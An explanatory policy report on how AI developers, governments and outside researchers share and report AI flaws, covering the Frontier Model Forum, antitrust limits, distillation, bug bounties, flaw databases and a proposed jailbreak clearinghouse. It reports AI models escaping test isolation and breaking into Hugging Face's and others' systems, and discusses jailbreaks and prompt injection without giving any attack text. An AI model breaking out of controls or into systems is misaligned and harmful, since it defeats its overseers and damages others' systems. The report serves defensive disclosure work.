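In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it, incident reporting and incident response. An incident from July 2026 illustrates the difference. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) recounts. The last row of this table shows what each activity could involve in such a case, not what the companies actually did:

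| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, including before anything goes wrong | After an incident that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Letting authorities see what is going wrong | Containing the harm and recovering |
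| After the break-in | OpenAI tells other developers how its models got out | OpenAI notifies a government body | OpenAI stops the tests, and Hugging Face replaces exposed passwords |

The Forum thinks that sharing flaws with other developers and reporting them to the government need different rules because companies do each for different reasons. Companies share flaws when they trust one another, and will share less if doing so could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. The Forum therefore argues that telling other developers about a flaw should not by itself create a duty to report it to the government.

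A law or agreement usually requires companies to report incidents, so they need to know exactly which incidents count. If the definition is too broad, the authority gets so many reports that it may miss the serious ones. The Forum would let companies share near misses voluntarily. It also wants deadlines that give companies time to find the cause, and it points out that requiring reports doesn't provide the people needed to respond to them.

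These points are sensible, but the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, and narrow definitions would save them work. If companies share a near miss only through a voluntary channel, the government learns of it only if one of them decides to mention it. One solution is to base the reporting duty on the incident alone. A company would then have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face whether or not it had told its competitors, so it would lose nothing by telling them.

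On November 12, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information, but announced no rule. In September, OpenAI adopted its own framework for publishing cases in which its models misbehave, such as by taking unauthorised actions. According to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026), a case can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. Publication reaches every developer, including those outside the Forum, but it works better for a model's own misbehaviour than for a jailbreak, which attackers could copy.

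### Companies that copy one another's models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor secretly does it with theirs. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

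Pooling information makes sense because a copier can spread its requests over several companies' models and look like an ordinary customer to each. CNAS has suggested what companies could usefully compare: details of suspicious accounts, where their traffic comes from, how they behave, and hashed prompts. (Hashing turns a text into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.)

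The companies have a commercial motive, because they worry that cheap imitations will take their customers. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate the cost at billions of dollars in profit a year.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made the safety case to a House subcommittee on June 4, arguing that a student model learns the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the student's developer publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities with no filter and no account to ban. Training one model on another's answers also makes jailbreaks more likely to work on both, as Angell and colleagues found.

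The network protects both profits and safeguards, and these purposes are hard to separate because blocking attempts to copy a model serves both. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, but that rule limits them little here, since a company can reasonably describe copying as a security problem.

Developers have different incentives for sharing jailbreaks than for sharing signs of copying. A developer that shares a jailbreak admits that its own safeguards failed and helps its competitors avoid the same embarrassment. Sharing signs of copying involves less of an admission, and the developer gains directly if others block the copier too, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers also competes with Claude. Companies may therefore share information about copying more readily. If members started giving jailbreaks to competitors outside the Forum, that would be better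 evidence that they put public safety first, because they would get little in return.

### How far antitrust law gets in the way

Just Security says that US companies are not working together to stop distillation, which seems to contradict Bloomberg. It quotes remarks by Meserole to Congress that explain the difference. Members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

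The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Sending a competitor the text of a jailbreak probably carries little antitrust risk, because it doesn't stop anyone from selling anything. The risk grows when companies agree on how to respond. If all six companies shut out the same customer, that could look like a boycott. If they all delayed their new models until they had fixed a shared flaw, a court might see an illegal limit on output, even if the delay made people safer. Felstead notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly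 because of such worries.

Companies have little official guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, by which time a jailbreak may have spread widely online. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 sharing law is poorly suited to information about distillation and weapons-related jailbreaks. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export law, and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it voluntarily.

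On July 23, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or help one another with six kinds of AI risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons, and a serious loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. In court, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to deal with a covered risk. An article in Just Security supports the bill, and its writers' organisation advised the sponsors.

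Antitrust law isn't the only barrier to sharing. The bill's supporters acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also discourage cooperation. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without a new law, so the present rules evidently allow such exchanges. The bill matters more for joint action, such as six large companies agreeing to delay their models. The risk of abuse is also greater there, because the delay would spare the companies the cost of racing one another. New guidance from the two agencies would be a more cautious first step. It would not stop private lawsuits, but companies could talk about copiers with less fear of the government.

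### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies and agencies would use it to share AI-related threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Its remit would be broader than the Forum's, and it could include companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

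The latest public news of it seems to date from February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo with several options was going through the government and that he knew of no completion date. The White House has since left CISA out of its public discussions of the new AI task force, as Geller reported, and this probably hasn't helped.

The government has meanwhile put more effort into Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. Bloomberg's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026) reported that a draft of the order behind it would open existing sharing programmes to AI companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive change in the order Trump signed in June was to cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. Rozen of Reuters reported that Gold Eagle also includes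 developers of open-source models. But its purpose is to get ordinary software patched, so it does not fill the gap the AI-ISAC was meant to fill.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own information-sharing centre, doubts that there is a gap. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centres look at all the threats to a sector together and already discuss AI with their members, and the government can already tell them about any AI threats it knows of. Meserole also told Congress that building on existing channels would be quicker than starting new ones.

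Both represent existing channels, so they have an interest in that conclusion. IT-ISAC's argument is persuasive for attacks that use AI, because a bank defends itself against a convincing fake email in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for flaws in the models themselves. A bank can report that its AI assistant followed instructions hidden in an email, but the model's developer has to fix the flaw, and other developers need to test for it. An existing ISAC could handle sharing about model flaws if it brought in the main developers and gave them a secure way to exchange jailbreaks.

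Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen told a conference he wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". A private body, separate from the federal centre, already had the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the body's opening that October. The body monitors threats to physical sites, undersea areas, the climate and space as well as AI. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer belongs to it.

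In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the group of agencies and companies that plans for major cyberattacks, published a playbook for AI. According to CISA (2025), the playbook guides partners on how to voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, describes the protections for what they share, and outlines what CISA will do with it. A company that uses AI can therefore report a problem without waiting for an AI-ISAC.

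### Do they have what makes an ISAC work?

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) needs enough members to notice most problems. Those members have to trust one another, act quickly and tell whoever sent a warning whether it was useful.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | In use since 2025 |
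| CISA's AI playbook | Agencies, companies and foreign partners | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Published in January 2025 |
| Federal AI-ISAC | Not settled | AI-related security threats | Apparently not open |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and operators of essential services, among others | Software flaws that AI finds | Open since July |

The Forum's main weakness is its narrow membership. It leaves out Chinese developers, startups and SpaceXAI. It also leaves out the hospitals and banks that use its members' models and may be the first to see an attack. Adding members would help but would make a leak more likely. If each company had an independent 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be 5.9% with six companies and 18.2% with twenty.

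Its small size probably helps members trust one another, since each knows who else is in the group and will need their cooperation again. Trust would be harder to build in a government-led centre. The charter of ANCHOR-CI, Homeland Security's new forum for critical infrastructure, omits the liability protections that companies valued in its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Fable 5 affair may have damaged trust more, because other developers may now hesitate to disclose flaws to anyone who might tell the government.

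Voluntary sharing also lets companies free-ride, even when they trust one another. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could require its members to share serious flaws, though the companies do not seem to have proposed this.

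Nobody outside the Forum can judge how quickly it responds, because it publishes no response times. Members can't block a jailbreak as automatically as a firewall blocks an address, because each member has to test it, decide how serious it is and perhaps retrain a filter. The severity rating that the Forum proposed in November could help members judge seriousness faster if all six companies used it in the same way.

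Feedback is just as hard to assess. A company that shares a jailbreak would want to know whether it worked on other companies' models and which defences stopped it. The joint guidance on dual-use prompts suggests that members do discuss this. CISA's playbook at least explains what the agency does with a report, but CISA does not seem to have published how many reports it has received or what came of them.

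The Forum has not said how many flaws its members have shared, which members shared them or how many they fixed. One company may be supplying nearly all the information, as a single platform did for CISA's automated system in 2024, or all six may contribute equally. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that companies will withhold information when nobody enforces sharing, and only figures for each member could show whether that has happened.

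The Forum could publish statistics that wouldn't help attackers, including the number of flaws shared each quarter, the median time from discovery to warning, the median time to a fix, and the proportion of shared jailbreaks that worked on at least one other member's model. If that proportion is close to zero, the six companies are mostly sending one another warnings they don't need, but if it is near the rates in the prompt injection competition, companies outside the Forum are missing warnings they could use.

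## Where can an outsider report a flaw in an AI model, and who gets to hear of it?

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and wants all four developers to fix it. CERT/CC could take one report of an ordinary software flaw and warn every supplier, but the researcher's options for reporting a jailbreak depend on which companies made the models and what kind of harm the jailbreak allows.

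### What each developer accepts

Anthropic's most open channel is for jailbreaks that help with hacking. In July 2026, Anthropic set up a programme for them on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of flaws. The programme covers only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they agree the timing with Anthropic.

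The terms are very different if the jailbreak gives information about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but only to accepted applicants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. They get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, with its filters in place, and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get past the filters. Anthropic sets the payment using an unpublished grading guide. Participants may say that they belong to the programme, but they need Anthropic's consent to tell anyone outside it about a jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed.

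OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. For comparison, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company now pays nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw. The earlier version of the biological bounty, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), put "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under the secrecy agreement.

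OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack one of OpenAI's agents at least half the time. This requirement saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

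Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. They tried Google's built-in reporting tools instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports sent through a separate form for illegal content. Neither tool lets users describe the technique that produced the answer. SpaceXAI asks people to email problems with its models. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025, with evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

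| Channel | Who can report a jailbreak | Highest reward | May the finder tell other affected developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes |
| Anthropic, biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Unclear without Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biological threats | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No published restriction known |
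| Google and Meta | Nobody, through their disclosure programmes | None | Not applicable |

Anthropic seems to be an exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to report such jailbreaks, though the company may have since removed it. Anthropic's public bug bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't reward jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether that covers emailed jailbreaks.

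Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one separately, and its bug bounty policy promises never to restrict such reports. But the bug bounty policy also prohibits researchers from revealing a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. On one reading, a researcher could tell Google that a technique works on Gemini but should not mention that it also works on Claude. The published terms of the biological programme, by contrast, have no exception for other developers.

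### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic's test questions would be much less useful if they became public. Details of its filters, or the text of a jailbreak that still works on other models, would help attackers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an agreement should cover full prompts and harmful answers. They object to agreements that last indefinitely and cover everything else too. They would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and let them tell governments and other affected developers. Their case for this last point is strong, because Anthropic can protect its test questions and filters without keeping Google from learning about a jailbreak of Gemini.

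Secrecy may also drive away people who find flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, said she could not see why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement to tell a company about its own faults, especially when they might not get paid. Someone who refuses to sign may post the jailbreak publicly or sell it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, finders have a reason to turn to the black market.

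The developers that exclude jailbreaks make a different argument, that many are trivial or have no clear fix. OpenAI's examples are a model using rude language or repeating what a search engine would find. The company will consider paying for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many jailbreaks fail the second condition because fixing them may mean retraining a filter or the model. This is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a weak reason to have no channel for reporting serious ones.

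Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help a victim prove negligence. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company has left a report unanswered because of it. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the sender still has a dated copy.

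### Where each choice ends

Even a developer that accepts a report may not fix the flaw. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who, with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT team, documented seven ways to jailbreak language models in July. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked his reports as resolved. A few days before the company's stock-market listing, he found that one still worked with the same prompts, and he says Anthropic did not reply when he reported this. The article is an unsigned summary of one side's account, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. But anyone who finds a jailbreak faces the same difficulty, because the developer alone decides when to close the case.

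The researcher with the four-model jailbreak therefore has several imperfect choices:

| Choice | Who hears of the jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Join a private bounty programme | One developer | The finder may have to stay silent permanently |
| Email each developer | Whoever reads the emails | Nobody has to answer or fix anything |
| Go to CERT/CC | The developers it contacts | Developers can decline to cooperate |
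| Submit it to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws | 0DIN and the affected developers | Another organisation holds a working jailbreak |
| Post it on social media | Everyone, including attackers | People can misuse it before a fix |

Posting the flaw publicly is the only option certain to reach all four developers, provided they are watching for such posts, but it is also the most dangerous.

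### Public collections of AI flaws

The researcher might also want to leave a public record, so that others can learn from the flaw. Several organisations collect AI failures, but they collect different things. The field counts in this table come from Longpre and colleagues, who compared the forms that people fill in to report a flaw or incident:

| Collection | What an entry describes | Fields on the form |
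|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A failure of security, ethics or performance, and the systems affected | 13–19 |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event, usually one that has appeared in the news | 19 |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack on an AI system, the attacker's tactics and possible defences | 53 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An event that caused harm, or a condition that could | 29, in a proposed framework |
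| 0DIN | A jailbreak or other flaw, and the models it works on | 10 |

AVID and 0DIN are the best places to report a jailbreak that no one has used yet. The AI Incident Database also accepts reports of hazards and vulnerabilities, but it mainly records what has already gone wrong. Those records are useful to a regulator or a company deciding whether to use AI for a particular job. A developer looking for something to fix will learn less from a news story about a chatbot's bad advice, because the story rarely gives the model's version or the exact prompt.

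MITRE ATLAS is closer to a handbook for security teams. It organises attacks by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access to a model or making it give wrong answers. MITRE shares the reports it receives with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found no way to make a report public through its form.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a monitor that tracks AI incidents and a separate framework for reporting them. When Longpre and colleagues examined the framework, it had no public form, but some countries, including the Netherlands, were using it to share information internally.

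There is little evidence on how complete these collections are or how often developers use them. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, about 56% more than the year before. The database draws heavily on news reports, so the increase could partly reflect more reporting about AI. AVID depends on what people choose to submit, so a model with few entries may be safe or may have had few testers.

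0DIN has the clearest practical use for its collection, testing new models against every jailbreak in it that has ever worked. In June 2026, after Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 made headlines, 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 others. Such claims help 0DIN's business, and nobody seems to have checked the number or said how serious the 11 were. But if the number is roughly right, officials suspended the model over one of about a dozen known jailbreaks.

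AI flaws also have no shared identifier. The same jailbreak could appear in AVID, 0DIN and a developer's private files under three different names, just as a software vulnerability could have several names before CVE.

### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems for their paper on FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many organisations. These were the five collections above, two forms from OpenAI, and one each from Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, CISA and AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies.

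The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on the MITRE ATLAS form. A short form is quick to fill in but may omit details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. The number of required fields varies less predictably. AIAAIC requires 9 of its 10 fields, while AVID requires 6.

Only three systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's) let people report anonymously, which matters to someone who has broken a developer's terms of use to find a flaw. Nine offer a way to make a report public. Eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers tell their competitors about reports.

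Organisations that receive reports said they need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because that changes how urgent the flaw is. Only Google and CERT/CC ask about this on their reporting forms.

The comparison is partly out of date. Longpre and colleagues examined Anthropic's form in July 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic closed what appears to be the programme behind it and directed people to a new one (Anthropic, 2026). The broader finding, that reporting one flaw in four models means filling in four different forms, still holds.

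The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted more detail. The largest group was 14 academics, 12 of them from universities where the paper's authors work. Nine experts came from AI developers and companies that host or build AI systems. The consultation is therefore a good source of design ideas but a less reliable guide to what developers in general will accept.

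### One report, several recipients

FLARE-AI takes the finder through eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone misuse it, and does it involve sexual images of children? If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

The other two answers determine which of four kinds of report the finder writes. The researcher's jailbreak would probably become a vulnerability report, since someone could misuse it but nobody has. A jailbreak that criminals had already used would probably become a security incident report. The remaining two kinds are for cases without a malicious user, and cover harm that has happened and hazards that might cause it.

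In the second step, the finder names the affected systems and can leave contact details. The form then shows only the questions that apply. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if misuse is plausible. The form also links to the usage policies of the selected products. Later questions cover harm to individuals and to society separately, because flattery that does little damage to one user could matter more across millions. The finder can also attach evidence and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, although a full report can have up to 30.

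In the last step, the finder downloads the report or chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests the developers of the affected models and other suitable bodies, such as CERT/CC for a security flaw or an incident database for harm that has occurred. It can convert the report into the formats that different recipients use. By default it keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke into FLARE-AI would not find a collection of working jailbreaks.

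Structured fields don't guarantee accurate reports. The paper's sample report, about a way to copy part of a model's weights, lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description names only two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Log4Shell's CVE record had a similar mismatch between its description and its data. Software that forwards reports automatically might miss a mismatch that a person would notice.

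FLARE-AI can send reports to dozens of organisations, by email or through a direct connection to their systems, though fewer have agreed to take part. Longpre and colleagues developed it with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several of these have committed to connect their systems. Developers don't have to act on the reports they receive, so a company that ignores emails about jailbreaks can ignore FLARE-AI's better-organised reports too.

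Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed problems they pointed out, such as unclear terms. There is no evidence yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

### The right to test a model

FLARE-AI builds on coordinated flaw disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. In coordinated disclosure for software, the finder and the supplier usually agree on what counts as a vulnerability. For AI, Cattell and colleagues wanted developers to state first what each model is for and what it should not do. A finder could then show that a model violates the developer's stated policy, and an independent panel could settle disagreements.

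Longpre and colleagues describe a trial of outside flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Participants received a detailed document on a model's purpose and limits, submitted reports with statistical evidence through a dedicated website, and could take disputes to a panel. The trial showed that outsiders and developers can follow such a process at an organised event, but it provides less evidence about whether a company would accept an unfavourable ruling on its main product.

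Finders also need protection from developers. Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, so the developer could close the tester's account or sue. In 2024 and 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find. They wanted it to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because losing access is the more likely penalty and stops the research immediately.

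Existing promises to protect researchers are only partial. In its bug bounty policy, for example, Anthropic says it will not take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The promise does not mention account closures, and it may not cover jailbreaks, which the policy places outside the programme's scope even though it invites people to report them by email.

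Developers reasonably worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. A safe harbour could require people to register before testing whether a model will give the most dangerous answers, or to report a success within a few days. Registration would discourage some honest testers, especially those who want to stay anonymous, so it makes more sense for tests involving weapons than for tests involving milder harms.

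### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to receive jailbreaks from outsiders all year round. This clearinghouse would check who the finders are and grade each jailbreak on a common severity scale, with outside specialists judging the answers it draws from the model. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards, the finder could publish the work and collect a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

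A shared publication date could help even when the developers already know about a flaw. In July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies disclosed the breaches separately, up to seven weeks apart. Until the last announcement, the public could not see how widespread the problem was.

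Unlike FLARE-AI, which keeps no reports, the clearinghouse could also recognise when two people had found the same jailbreak, remind a developer that had not replied, and test the jailbreak again after a fix. A retest would have quickly shown whether the jailbreak that Anthropic marked as resolved still worked.

To do this, it would have to store working jailbreaks, so a leak would be serious. It could store only general descriptions and send developers the full text encrypted, but then it could not check their fixes. A better compromise may be to keep the text on computers with no internet connection and delete it once no important model is still vulnerable, though that may never happen for open-weight models.

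Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the participating developers pay for the rewards. One hundred universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's top rate of $50,000 would cost $5 million, a small sum for such companies. The greater risk is that a developer unhappy with its grades could stop paying. Contributions fixed several years in advance would reduce that risk, and so would a mixture of funders, which CVE has never had. The clearinghouse would also need a rule for counting jailbreaks, or finders could earn more by submitting one technique as ten variations.

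Fear of liability could keep developers from taking part. The clearinghouse would hold an independent record of when it warned each company, and a victim's lawyers would want to see it. The record would help a company that had fixed the flaw quickly, so it seems most threatening to developers that expect to be slow. Their users would also gain the most from outside pressure. The clearinghouse might also need legal protection, since its staff would handle dangerous material and the 2015 information-sharing law is a poor fit for jailbreaks about weapons.

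Published jailbreak counts could also mislead readers, because a popular model attracts more testers and so could have more recorded jailbreaks than a less secure model that few people test. A developer might reasonably refuse to join if it expected newspapers to treat the counts as a ranking. Comparing how long developers take to fix serious jailbreaks would be fairer, although that also depends on how hard each one is to fix.

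In return, developers would get earlier warnings, fewer surprises on social media and less work sorting weak reports. Anthropic already accepts most of the proposed terms for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. If outside pressure is the reason, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, other developers may wait for a similar crisis, or for a law or large customers to require them to join.

A clearinghouse could still start with only a few members, because it can email a report to a company that has not joined. However, it would have less power over that company than Project Zero has over a software supplier. When a deadline passed, it could announce that a model has an unfixed jailbreak, but it could not responsibly publish the jailbreak's text.
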